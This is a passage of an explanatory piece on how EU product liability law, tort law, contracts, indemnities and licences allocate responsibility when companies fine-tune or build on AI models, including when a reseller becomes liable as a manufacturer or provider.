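- If a third company substantially changes the app and resells it, that company is liable as a manufacturer, except for a defect in a part its change didn't affect.

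A modification can be substantial here because it creates a new danger, however little compute it took. A company could therefore become liable as a manufacturer after an hour of fine-tuning that removes a model's warnings about overdoses, even if it used far less compute than the AI Act's threshold for model providers.

The directive also has gaps. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a bank whose assistant paid the wrong people. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for that product.

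Liability also works better for accidents than for deliberate attacks. A hospital whose network is attacked would struggle to show that the model was defective, and the criminals who built the scaffold are unlikely to pay compensation.

Ordinary tort law asks whether someone took reasonable care. Williams and colleagues point out that a downstream developer may foresee its product's risks more easily than the model developer can. The maker of the medicine app knows that patients will act on its answers, while the developer of a general model can only guess whether they will.

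### What contracts can pass on

Companies can also divide the risk by contract. Williams and colleagues cite OpenAI's business terms as an example of a model developer disclaiming liability for others' modifications. One company can also promise to cover another's losses, which is called an indemnity. For example, the app company might agree to repay the model developer for any claim that results from its database.

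An app company's promise to indemnify the model developer is worth only what the app company can pay. If a court orders the developer to pay €50 million and the app company has €2 million, the developer may have to bear the other €48 million. A contract between the two companies also doesn't bind the injured patient, and under the Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can't use one to escape liability to that person. A large model developer therefore has reason to check what a small customer is building, even if the customer has signed an indemnity.

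Licences can restrict modifications too. For open-source models, the European Commission accepts reasonable safety restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to the public. Such restrictions give the developer grounds to sue a company that ignores them, but they do little against someone the developer can't identify.

Suppose a developer outside the EU supplies a model to another company outside the EU and clearly forbids its use in the EU. If that company builds the model into a product and sells the product in the EU anyway, the European Commission treats the company, not the original developer, as the model's provider. The company would then have to document training it took no part in, and the original developer has no obvious reason to supply the information needed.
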